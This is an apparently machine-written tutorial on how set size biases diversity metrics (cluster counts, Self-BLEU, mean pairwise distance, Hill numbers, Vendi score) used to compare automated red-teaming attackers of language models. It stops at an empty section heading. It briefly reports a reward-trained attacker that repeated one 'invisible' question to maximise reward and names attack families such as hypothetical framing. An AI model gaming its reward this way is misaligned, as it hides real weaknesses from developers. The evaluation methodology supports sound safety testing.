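# Sample size and rarefaction in comparing the diversity of red-team prompt sets

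## What a diversity figure for a prompt set measures

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, so that its developers can find failures before users do. At first people wrote most of the prompts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described such an effort at the AI company Anthropic and released 38,961 of the attacks. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model (the attacker) to write prompts for the model under test, and a classifier to pick out the harmful answers. Papers on such attackers commonly report the attack success rate, which *PersonaTeaming* (2026) defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, and some measure of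 diversity, meaning how much the prompts differ from one another.

A prompt set's diversity figure can reflect its size as well as its variety. Suppose one method yields 1,000 successful prompts and another yields 200, and a clustering program finds more groups of similar prompts among the 1,000. The first method may produce more varied prompts, or the program may have found more groups only because it had more prompts to sort.

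Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, sampled 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, kept the successful ones and counted the clusters they formed. Their own attacker, S-GFN, had 976 successes in 107 clusters. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker from another group, had only 79 successes, but these formed 78 clusters, so almost no two were alike. S-GFN has more clusters, but Jailbreak-R1 is more diverse on two other measures, averaged over three trials. It scores 0.80 against S-GFN's 0.48 on an embedding-based diversity score, and 0.07 against 0.64 on self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which lower means more diverse. Both results can be correct, because 79 prompts cannot form more than 79 clusters, while the other two measures have no such ceiling.

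Researchers report diversity because an attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one kind of prompt. Perez and colleagues wanted varied test prompts to catch varied failures. When they sampled questions from an untrained attacker, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each success. With the lightest of three penalties for drifting from its starting point, it drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible" because it kept asking "what would you do if you were invisible?" Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to overfitting, in which the attacker settles on whatever earns the reward and repeats it nearly word for word. *VERA-V* (2025)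 measures diversity because a developer who tests only against such prompts may miss most of a model's weaknesses and overestimate its robustness.

Friedman and Dieng (2023) point out in *The Vendi Score* that random noise can score very well on their diversity measure and similar ones, so a diversity figure needs to be reported with a quality figure.

### From a list of prompts to a number

A diversity figure measures a prompt set, whose size, n, is the number of prompts that enter the calculation after any filtering. For the cluster counts above, n is 976 for S-GFN and 79 for Jailbreak-R1. Both had 1,024 attempts, which makes the comparison look more even than it is.

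Most measures start with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is usually the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing this for every pair of prompts gives a table with n rows and n columns, the similarity matrix K, with ones down the diagonal because each prompt is identical to itself. The general name for a function that fills such a table is a kernel. What remains is to boil K down to a single number, and here the measures part ways.

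*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which scores generated text in this way, warns that the absolute value depends on the encoder and the similarity function, so it can be used to compare systems only under the same encoder. This also applies to red-teaming figures. Kwon and colleagues used the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used bge-large-en-v1.5. Readers cannot tell which prompts were more varied by comparing a distance of 0.48 from the first encoder with one of 0.22 from the second.

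**Mean pairwise distance** is the plainest summary of K. It averages one minus the similarity over all pairs of different prompts:

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-K_{ij}).$$

Tava measured the diversity of an attacker's prompts during training by taking eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests and averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. In the first of three runs, the mean distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143 while the success rate on the first attempt rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of that fall may be due to length, because longer attacks were closer together even before training and the attacks in that run nearly doubled in length.

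An average over pairs also hides groups of near-duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, and average dissimilarity ranked one of them among the most diverse although its output included groups of identical or nearly identical molecules. The average stayed high because most pairs were still far apart. It also rises more slowly as variety grows. With m equally large, mutually unrelated groups of identical items, their version of the measure (which includes each item's pairing with itself) equals 1 − 1/m, so going from 10 groups to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

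**Self-BLEU** needs no encoder. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed scoring each generated text with all the others as its references and averaging the results. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it, for a set S of texts,

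$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\;S\setminus\{s\}).$$

A high Self-BLEU score means the text is repetitive, but papers calculate the score in different ways. Perez and colleagues took each question's highest BLEU against 1,000 others, and they sampled 2,598 questions from every method to match the size of the human-written set. *PersonaTeaming* compares prompts in pairs, using only single words, and reports one minus the result so that higher means more diverse.

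**Cluster count** is the number of groups of prompts that the analyst treats as the same kind. A common way to find them is greedy clustering, which takes the prompts one at a time and adds each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough to the prompts already there, or starts a new cluster if it isn't. Kwon and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.7 and report more clusters at higher thresholds. They also tried two other procedures on the same prompts. Louvain, which looks for communities in a network of similar prompts, found 88 clusters for S-GFN and 78 for Jailbreak-R1. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, found 81 for S-GFN and 8 for Jailbreak-R1. The drop for Jailbreak-R1 makes sense, because prompts scattered thinly across the space form few dense regions. Variety can therefore raise the cluster count under one procedure and lower it under another.

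Types can also come from labels. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by risk category (14 in all, such as privacy or hate) and by attack style (such as role play or slang), reasoning that distances between embeddings may miss what matters about an attack. Beutel and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked at the prompts of an attacker that did well on the usual diversity measures. The prompts used fairly few tactics. They then designed a diversity measure for style and tactics.

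### Effective numbers of types

A bare count of types treats a type with 500 prompts and a type with one prompt alike. Ecologists met this problem with species long ago, and the Hill numbers, after the ecologist M. O. Hill, are their standard answer. In a prompt set where type s has the share p<sub>s</sub>, the Hill number of order q is, in the notation of *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026),

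$$D_q=\Big(\sum_{s}p_s^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The result is an effective number: D<sub>q</sub> = 5 means that the set is as diverse, at that order, as one with five equally common types. Raising q gives rare types less weight. At q = 0 every type that occurs counts once, so D₀ is the plain count. The formula breaks down at q = 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy,

$$D_1=\exp\Big(-\sum_s p_s\ln p_s\Big).$$

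At q = 2, the Hill number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the chance that two prompts picked at random, with replacement, are of the same type. There is a good case for using the Hill numbers. Leinster proved in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that, if similarity between types is ignored, they are the only measures of diversity that meet a short list of reasonable requirements (recounted in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023).

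In Tava's experiment, for example, an automatic labeller assigned each successful attack to one of seven families, such as hypothetical framing or a request to translate or summarise. Pooled over the runs, the largest family had 53% of the successes in the first three rounds of attack generation and 63% in the last three. D₀ barely changes, because all seven families occur in the early rounds and at least six occur in the late ones. D₁ falls from about 3.8 to 3.0, and D₂ from 2.9 to 2.3, because the successes became more concentrated in one family.

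Hill numbers need types, and someone has to draw the lines between them. The Vendi score does without the lines. Friedman and Dieng define it for any kernel that gives identical items a similarity of 1 and is positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues and that cosine similarity meets. Let λ₁, …, λ<sub>n</sub> be the eigenvalues of K/n, the similarity matrix with every entry divided by n. Then

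$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big),$$

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone. Loosely speaking, a group of similar prompts produces one large eigenvalue, and its size reflects the group's share of the set. The eigenvalues of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares in the formula for D₁. The score runs from 1, when all prompts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

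In one test, Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of sets of five captions for the same image. Sets written by five people averaged 4.88, the equivalent of nearly five distinct captions, while sets from a standard text-generation procedure had the equivalent of about three.

### Four prompts by hand

Take a prompt set with n = 4. Prompts 1 and 2 are the same question about being invisible. Prompts 3 and 4 are the same request for a cruel joke. Suppose that the kernel gives 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs. Then

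$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), which is half the original vector, so ½ is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue ½, and the vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0. The entropy of the eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0 is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, so the Vendi score is exp(ln 2) = 2.

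The Hill number of order 1 is also 2, because two types with shares ½ and ½ give D₁ = exp(ln 2) = 2. Pasarkar and Dieng proved that the two measures agree whenever prompts of the same type are identical and prompts of different types have similarity 0, because the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are then exactly the shares of the types. With three copies of one prompt and one of the other, for example, the eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼ and both measures give 1.75. Pasarkar and Dieng also use the result to define a Vendi score of every order q, by replacing the shares in the Hill formula with the eigenvalues. The order-2 version, one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is also called the RKE score.

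Here are the measures' values for the four prompts and for two extreme sets of the same size. "Unrelated" prompts have a similarity of 0 and no words in common.

| Measure | Two identical pairs | Four identical prompts | Four unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU (low = diverse) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster count | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
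| Vendi score | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Unlike the other measures, Self-BLEU gives the two pairs the same score as four copies of a single prompt, because every prompt has an exact copy among its references and so gets the full BLEU score of 1. The mean distance of 0.67 is an average over six pairs, four at distance 1 and two at distance 0. Counting each prompt's pairing with itself, as Friedman and Dieng do, lowers the mean to 0.5.

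Real prompts rarely have a similarity of exactly 0. If the encoder gives the question and the joke a similarity of 0.5 instead, the two nonzero eigenvalues become ¾ and ¼ and the Vendi score drops from 2 to 1.75, even though the prompts are the same. At a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.38. Tava's untrained attacker has a mean distance of about 0.22, which means an average similarity of 0.78. Eight prompts that all had exactly that similarity to one another would have a Vendi score of only 2.4. A low score can therefore come from repetitive prompts or from an encoder that gives all prompts fairly high similarities.

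### A fixed list or the generator behind it

A reader might use any of these numbers to judge the variety of this list of prompts or the variety of the output of the generator that wrote it.

A developer might have 79 successful attacks and plan to train a model to refuse them. The Vendi score of those 79 prompts, under a stated encoder, needs no correction for set size and no confidence interval, because the developer is not using it to estimate anything. The encoder may still measure the similarity between attacks poorly, but more prompts would not fix that. The same applies to a published collection, such as the one from Ganguli and colleagues, as long as the question is what the collection contains.

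The claim that one attack method is more diverse than another is usually that the method would keep producing more varied prompts if someone ran it again or for longer. Whether the list of prompts is the product or only a sample depends partly on the kind of method. Wang and colleagues separate prompt-level red-teaming, which searches for good prompts directly, from generator-level red-teaming, which trains a model that can write new prompts on demand. The list may well be the product of a prompt-level search, but a generator's list is a sample, and the quantity of interest is the population value, which is the value the measure would take with unlimited prompts from the same generator. If a paper scores only successful prompts, the generator is the attacker together with the success filter.

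Using a sample in this way requires assumptions that description does not. One, which Friedman and Dieng state when they define the Vendi score, is that the items are independent draws. Set size also starts to matter, because a larger sample tends to contain more types and, as a later section shows, the Vendi score grows with n.

Tava's family labels show how little a small sample may reveal. The untrained attacker had 20 successes from three families, while the first three rounds of training produced 541 successes from all seven. These counts describe the two lists correctly, but how strong they are as evidence about the attackers varies by family. Claims of official authority made up 0.7% of the 541. If the untrained attacker had used them at that rate, 20 independent successes would have included none 87% of the time, so their absence is almost no evidence of a difference. Hypothetical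 framing made up 14.4%, and at that rate 20 successes would miss it only about 4% of the time. Its absence is decent evidence that the untrained attacker succeeded with it less often, though the two samples also came from different sets of harmful requests.

A confidence interval alone does not turn a description of a prompt set into an inference about its generator. Tava computes its intervals by resampling the harmful requests while keeping fixed the trained attacker and the eight attacks it wrote for each request. The intervals therefore account for variation in the choice of requests but, as Tava acknowledges, not for variation in the attacks written for each request or between training runs.

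The counts of 107 for S-GFN and 78 for Jailbreak-R1 are good evidence that S-GFN produced more distinct kinds of working attack out of 1,024 attempts. That matters to someone who wants as many kinds of attack as possible from a fixed number of attempts. The counts don't show whether S-GFN's successful attacks are more varied than the same number of successful attacks from Jailbreak-R1. Testing that requires counting clusters in equal numbers of successes from each attacker.

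## Theory: how cluster counts and pairwise measures depend on set size

The number of types in a prompt set depends on n even when everyone agrees which prompt belongs to which type. Suppose that a generator writes prompts of type s with probability p<sub>s</sub>, and that the draws are independent. A single prompt misses type s with probability 1 − p<sub>s</sub>, so all n prompts miss it with probability (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The set therefore contains at least one prompt of type s with probability 1 − (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of types:

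$$S(n)=\sum_s\big[1-(1-p_s)^n\big].$$

Ecologists use this formula for the number of species in a sample of n animals or plants. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2013) credits it to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

With 100 equally likely types, S(n) is 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>). The same generator therefore yields about 40 types at n = 50, 87 at n = 200 and 100 at n = 1,000. If S-GFN and Jailbreak-R1 had both drawn their successes from these 100 types, Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes would contain about 55 types and S-GFN's 976 would contain practically all of them.

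A sample can miss types even when it has more prompts than there are types. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examine a claim that language models give near-identical answers to creative prompts. They ask how many of 25 models would appear in a random draw of 50 responses from a pool of 1,250 if each model had written 50 of the responses in the pool. The draw misses any given model with probability 0.125, so the expected number of models in it is 21.9.

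Rare types make the count level off much later. For example, a second generator might also have 100 types, but with ten of them making up 90% of the output and the other 90 sharing the remaining 10%.

| n | 100 equally common types | 10 common and 90 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 15 |
| 200 | 87 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

The uneven generator needs about 1,700 prompts to reach the 87 types that the even one reaches with 200. Each rare type makes up one prompt in 900, and even 900 prompts have only a 63% chance of including it. The slope of the curve shows how much is still missing. Going from n prompts to n + 1 adds, on average,

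$$S(n+1)-S(n)=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^n$$

types, which is the probability that the next prompt belongs to a type not yet seen. After 1,000 prompts from the uneven generator, about one new prompt in 30 still brings a new type.

Language-model outputs can have tails like this. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time is compared to in each of 750 metaphors. A river appears in 80.5% of the responses. Of the 37 different comparisons, 23 appear in fewer than seven responses each. A pool of 2,150 responses from other models has 144 comparisons, although a river appears in an even larger share of them, 90.2%. Set size only partly explains the higher count, because one model in the larger pool answers with long lists of metaphors, and 66 of the 144 comparisons occur only in its responses.

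### What the clustering procedure adds

The formula assumes that the types exist before sampling. A clustering procedure derives the clusters from the sample, so the procedure and its settings also affect how the count changes with n.

K-means sorts items into k groups around k centres, and the analyst chooses k in advance. If k is 50, the cluster count is 50 whether the set has 79 prompts or 976, so only the sizes of the groups carry information about variety.

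Procedures with a distance threshold do give counts that depend on the data. *How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such measure, #Circles, for sets of molecules. It is the largest number of items that one can pick from the set so that every two are more than a distance t apart. Adding items can never lower it. Nor can adding prompts lower the number of clusters in greedy clustering if the order of the earlier prompts stays fixed, because each further prompt either joins a cluster or starts one. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) points out that the result depends heavily on t. If t is too high, every set scores 1, and if it is too low, every set scores its number of unique items.

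The threshold also determines how strongly the count depends on n. With 100 equally likely types, going from 200 prompts to 1,000 raises the expected count by 15%. If a stricter threshold splits each type into ten equally likely ones, the same increase in prompts more than triples the expected count, from 181 to 632. Researchers using different thresholds can therefore reach different conclusions about whether set size matters, even with the same prompts and the same two set sizes.

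HDBSCAN, the density-based procedure, has a minimum cluster size m and treats prompts outside any cluster as noise. A type with probability p has np prompts on average, so the set must usually contain about m/p prompts before that type can form a cluster. Suppose HDBSCAN found every type with at least 15 prompts and nothing else. The generator with 100 equally likely types would then yield about 8 clusters at n = 1,000, where the average type has ten prompts, and about 90 at n = 2,000. In practice, HDBSCAN can also merge neighbouring groups, but the minimum still has a large effect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran it on 750 responses for each of twelve topics, and raising the minimum from 5 to 50 cut the median number of clusters from 32.5 to 4. With the minimum at 50, HDBSCAN found two clusters in the pool of 2,150 responses and none in subsamples of 750.

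Some analysts raise the minimum cluster size in proportion to n. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) clusters about 271,000 Reddit documents using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 541, or 0.2% of the total. Five of six runs produced six clusters, and the other produced twelve. A proportional minimum should make the count less sensitive to n, since each type has to hold a fixed share of the set. But it also excludes rare types, however many prompts the analyst collects.

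Set size can even reverse a ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a mixture model, which treats the embeddings as clusters, each scattered around a central direction. It chooses the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes each extra cluster. The improvement in fit from a real extra cluster grows roughly in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of n, so larger samples support more clusters. The procedure found 42 clusters in the 2,150 responses and 31 in the authors' own 750, which makes the larger pool look more varied. In three subsamples of 750 from the larger pool, it found only 16 to 18. Those subsamples came from 15 models instead of 43, which probably explains some of the drop. Still, comparing at equal n is fairer, and it makes the authors' own pool look more varied.

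### Fixing the types before counting

Rerunning the clustering program at each set size mixes two effects. A larger sample contains more types, and the program may also draw the boundaries between types differently.

In *Topeax*, Kardos (2026) gives an example in which the number of clusters grows with sample size mainly because of where the programs draw cluster boundaries. Kardos ran BERTopic and Top2Vec, two widely used programs for sorting texts into topics, on posts from 20 internet discussion groups, using samples of 250, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 posts as well as the whole corpus. The number of topics kept growing, reaching 232 for BERTopic and 145 for Top2Vec on the whole corpus. Unseen discussion groups can hardly explain this, because if the 20 groups are about equally common, then by the expected-types formula 250 posts should already contain all of them. The programs were splitting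 the groups ever more finely, and past a certain sample size their clusters matched the original groups less well. Some finer topics could still be meaningful, since a discussion group can cover several subjects. Kardos's own program, Topeax, settled at about 10 to 12 topics from 5,000 posts onwards, but partly by merging related groups, such as cars and motorcycles.

Alternatively, the analyst can fix the types once by pooling the prompts from all the methods under comparison, clustering the pool, and giving every prompt a permanent label. To get a count at n = 200, the analyst draws 200 prompts from one method and counts the distinct labels among them, without clustering again. The count still rises with n, but now only because larger samples include more of the fixed types. Comparing methods at equal n removes that effect too, which is the idea behind rarefaction.

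If one method contributes 976 prompts to the pool and another 79, the larger set has more influence on where the cluster boundaries fall. A density-based program may then divide the larger set finely while treating most of the smaller set as noise. Pooling equal numbers from each method avoids this. The analyst also needs a rule for noise, because BERTopic and Top2Vec each left about a third of Kardos's posts without a topic. Dropping noise prompts removes the unusual ones, but counting each as its own type lets them dominate the total. The labels cover only what was in the pool, so a prompt from a method added later may belong to a type that has no label.

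### Mean distance stays put, at a price

Unlike the expected cluster count, the expected mean pairwise distance does not depend on the set size n. Each pair of different prompts consists of two independent draws from the generator, so every pair has the same expected distance, μ. The average over pairs therefore also has expectation μ, however many pairs it covers.

This holds only if the average leaves out self-pairs. An average over all n² entries of the distance table includes n zeros from the diagonal, and its expectation is

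$$\frac{n(n-1)}{n^2}\,\mu=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mu.$$

Chen, Wu and Shen (2018), in *Evaluation of the estimate bias magnitude of the Rao's quadratic diversity index*, measured the effect of including self-pairs in ecologists' version of mean distance. They drew repeated samples from an Italian plant community whose true value was 1.448. With 30 plants per sample, the usual formula, which includes self-pairs, averaged 1.399, and the formula without them averaged 1.448. The bias is small for most prompt sets (1.3% at n = 79 and 0.1% at n = 976), but it matters for groups as small as the eight attacks per request in Tava's experiment, where self-pairs would lower the mean by an eighth. Multiplying the mean by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

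The unbiased formula has the same expected value at every sample size, but its estimates are less precise when the sample is small. In the same simulations, its typical error was 0.056 with 30 plants and 0.0035 with 5,000.

The argument about pairs also applies to labelled types. Let the distance be 0 within a type and 1 between types. The mean distance is then one minus the share of pairs that match, and *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) proves that this share,

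$$\frac{\sum_s n_s(n_s-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where n<sub>s</sub> is the number of prompts of type s, is an unbiased estimate of Σp<sub>s</sub>² for any n of at least 2. One divided by Σp<sub>s</sub>² is the Hill number of order 2, so it's tempting to divide one by the estimate. That step brings the bias back, and the result is very unstable when few pairs match. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes fell into 78 clusters, which means that exactly one pair out of 3,081 matched. Taken literally, the estimate is 3,081 effective types. A second matching pair would have halved it, and with no matching pair it would have been infinite.

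Mean distance is stable because it gives rare types almost no weight. The uneven generator above has an expected mean distance of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a generator with ten equally common types and no rare ones. A developer who wants to know about unusual attacks would see almost no difference between the two.

Mean pairwise distance also does not capture how the prompts are arranged. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a unit square. Four piles of four identical points, one in each corner, have a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible. An even four-by-four grid has a mean distance of only 0.71, although it has 16 different points instead of four.

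Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures in real text. Of their twelve topics, responses about time were the least diverse for each model by mean distance. But time ranked 11th and 12th, among the most diverse, on two measures that estimate how many directions the embeddings vary in. Its responses stayed close together but differed in many small ways. A paper that reports only one of these rankings can give a misleading impression, even though neither is wrong.

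Xie and colleagues object to mean distance for another reason. They require that a measure of a set's coverage never fall when items are added, but mean distance can. Two prompts at distance 1 have a mean distance of 1, and adding a copy of either lowers it to 0.67. This drop makes sense when measuring how repetitive a generator is, but it is a fault when measuring the coverage of a developer's collection of attacks, since the developer loses nothing by keeping the copy.

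### Self-BLEU, nearest neighbours and sums

Self-BLEU usually rises with n because each text has more references in which to find a match. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, work out the simplest case, in which every text is a single word. A text scores 1 if its word occurs among the other n − 1 texts and 0 if it doesn't. If word i has probability p<sub>i</sub>, the expected Self-BLEU is

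$$\sum_i p_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^{\,n-1}\big].$$

For 100 equally likely words, the formula gives a Self-BLEU of 0.39 at n = 50, 0.86 at n = 200 and 1.00 at n = 1,000. A diversity score defined as one minus Self-BLEU would fall from 0.61 to 0.14 to 0 with no change in the generator. Chao and colleagues give the same formula for the expected sample coverage of n − 1 draws, meaning the share of the generator's probability that belongs to types already seen. In this simple case, Self-BLEU therefore approaches 1 as the sample grows for any generator with a finite vocabulary, however varied.

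Real prompts contain longer word sequences, which are rarer, so the rise is slower. An extra reference can add matches but can't remove any. (BLEU also penalises short texts by comparing their length with the references, so the full score could occasionally move the other way.)

The larger of two sets therefore tends to look more diverse by cluster count and less diverse by Self-BLEU. S-GFN fits this pattern, with more clusters than Jailbreak-R1 but a worse Self-BLEU. If the Self-BLEU calculation used all the other successes as references, the difference in set size would have contributed to both results.

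Papers differ widely in how many references they use. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) scores each of 1,000 texts against 4,999 others, while *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses 10,000 samples. Wang and colleagues describe a red-teaming version in which each prompt's references are all the prompts before it. In the one-word case, a prompt then scores 0 if its word is new and 1 otherwise, so the expected average is 1 − S(n)/n. For 100 equally likely words, this average rises from 0.21 at n = 50 to 0.90 at n = 1,000.

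One remedy is to give every text the same number of randomly chosen references. Another is to use one reference at a time. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) does this by averaging BLEU over all pairs of different texts. The expected score is then the same at every n, for the same reason that the expected mean distance is.

**Nearest-neighbour distance**, the distance from each prompt to the most similar other prompt, falls as n grows because a larger set contains more candidates for the closest match. If prompts spread smoothly over a space of d dimensions, the average distance falls roughly in proportion to n<sup>−1/d</sup>. A hundredfold increase in n reduces it to a tenth of its original value in two dimensions, but only to about four-fifths in twenty. Exact copies make it fall much faster. If there are 100 equally likely types, with identical prompts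 within each type and unrelated prompts across types, the average distance equals one minus Self-BLEU in the one-word case and is almost 0 at n = 1,000.

**Summed distances** mostly grow with set size because there are more terms. The sum over all pairs has the expectation μn(n − 1)/2, so a set of 1,000 prompts scores about 25 times as high as a set of 200 from the same generator. Some versions divide by n, but the score still grows in proportion to n − 1. The sum of nearest-neighbour distances is less predictable. Xie and colleagues note that summed measures tend to increase as a set grows, but if prompts fall into 100 types and those within a type are identical, this sum peaks at about 37 near n = 100 and then falls towards 0 as every prompt gains a duplicate.

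Whether a pairwise measure rises or falls with set size also depends on whether a paper sums distances or similarities. Wang and colleagues write the embedding-based diversity used in earlier red-teaming work as minus the sum of a prompt's cosine similarities to the others. When most similarities are positive, that figure falls as the set grows, whereas a sum of distances would rise.

The choice among these measures matters in practice because software makes them all easy to calculate. The tool that Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present in *emb-diversity* offers 22 embedding-based measures, including mean, summed and nearest-neighbour distances. They tested it on text from one to four sources and kept every mixture at 1,000 lines, so differences in set size could not affect the result. Going from three sources to four raised the mean distance only from 0.941 to 0.952, while the Vendi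 score rose from 179 to 203.

A measure that changes with n may still be the better choice when n is equal across sets. Xie and colleagues compared measures on 10,000 chemical compounds labelled for 50 kinds of biological activity. In random subsets of a fixed size, #Circles and the sum of nearest-neighbour distances tracked the number of activities in the subset notably better than the other measures, including mean distance. At least for molecules, equalizing set sizes worked better than switching to a measure that does not depend on set size.

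### Direction of change and simplest correction

| Measure | As n grows | Reason | Simplest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of fixed types | Rises, then levels off | Rare types take many draws to appear | Compare at equal n |
| Cluster count, re-clustered at each n | Usually rises | More types appear and the boundaries move | Cluster the pooled prompts once, then compare at equal n |
| k-means cluster count | Stays the same | The analyst sets it | Count the pooled clusters that each method reaches, at equal n |
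| Mean distance, different prompts only | Same on average | Every pair has the same expected distance | None needed, but small sets are noisy |
| Mean distance with self-pairs | Rises slightly | The zeros on the diagonal carry less weight | Multiply by n/(n − 1) |
| Self-BLEU against all others | Usually rises, so one minus Self-BLEU falls | More references give more matches | Use equal numbers of references, or average over pairs |
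| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Falls | More candidates for the closest match | Compare at equal n |
| Sum of all pairwise distances | Rises roughly with n² | More pairs to add up | Divide by the number of pairs |
| Sum of nearest-neighbour distances | Usually rises, but can fall if there are many copies | More terms, each of them smaller | Compare at equal n |

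## Theory: how the Vendi score depends on set size

The Vendi score doesn't sort prompts into types, but it depends on set size for much the same reason as a cluster count: a small prompt set misses some of what its generator can write. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the set size n grows. This holds for every generator that draws prompts independently and every kernel the Vendi score allows.

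### Why the expected log score never falls

The proof is short once the score is in a convenient form. Scale each prompt's embedding to length 1 and call it φ<sub>i</sub>, so that the cosine similarity of two prompts is the product φ<sub>i</sub>·φ<sub>j</sub>. Then form the matrix

$$C_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i\varphi_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix C<sub>n</sub> has one row and one column per embedding dimension, whereas K/n has one of each per prompt, but the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues and therefore the same Vendi score. Unlike K/n, C<sub>n</sub> is a plain average with one term for each prompt. H(C) denotes the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix C, which is the log of the Vendi score.

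Now take n + 1 prompts and leave out each one in turn. This produces n + 1 smaller sets, each with its own matrix C<sup>(−i)</sup>. Every prompt appears in n of them, so the average of the smaller matrices is exactly C<sub>n+1</sub>. Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies:

$$H(C_{n+1})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}H\big(C^{(-i)}\big).$$

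Each smaller set consists of n independent draws, so the expectation of every term on the right is the expected log score at n. The expected log score at n + 1 is therefore at least as high.

A set of two copies of prompt A and one unrelated prompt B illustrates this. The full set has a log score of 0.637. Leaving out either copy of A gives ln 2 = 0.693, and leaving out B gives 0, so the average log score with one prompt left out is 0.462. The theorem is about averages, so adding a particular prompt can still lower the score. For example, adding a second copy of A to a set containing A and B lowers the score from 2 to 1.89.

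The inequality holds wherever the n + 1 prompts came from, even if they were not independent. So for any fixed prompt set, the average log score of its random subsets never falls as the subsets get larger. The theorem does not cover the expected score itself, because taking the exponential may not preserve concavity.

Farnia and colleagues also bound the gap between a single set's log score and its expected value at the same n. At n = 1,000, the bound is 0.67 with 95% probability, or a factor of about two in the score. (They also give a simpler version that would yield 0.34, but it relies on an inequality that doesn't hold.) The actual scatter can be much smaller. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) found that random subsets of the same size from image datasets had remarkably similar scores. This makes the effect of set size easy to overlook, because the scores of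 several sets of 200 prompts may agree and still all be too low by about the same amount.

The same argument works for the conditional Vendi score, a variant that measures the variety remaining after accounting for an input. In red-teaming, the input could be the harmful request that each attack pursues. The logarithm of this score is the entropy of the inputs and outputs together minus the entropy of the inputs alone. A difference of two concave functions need not be concave, so Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, prove separately that this one is. They then compare the output of open language models with their training text, using 20,000 samples of each. For OLMo, the training text scores 339 and the most varied model output scores 297. Because both sides have the same n, a difference in set size can't explain the gap.

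### The size of the shortfall

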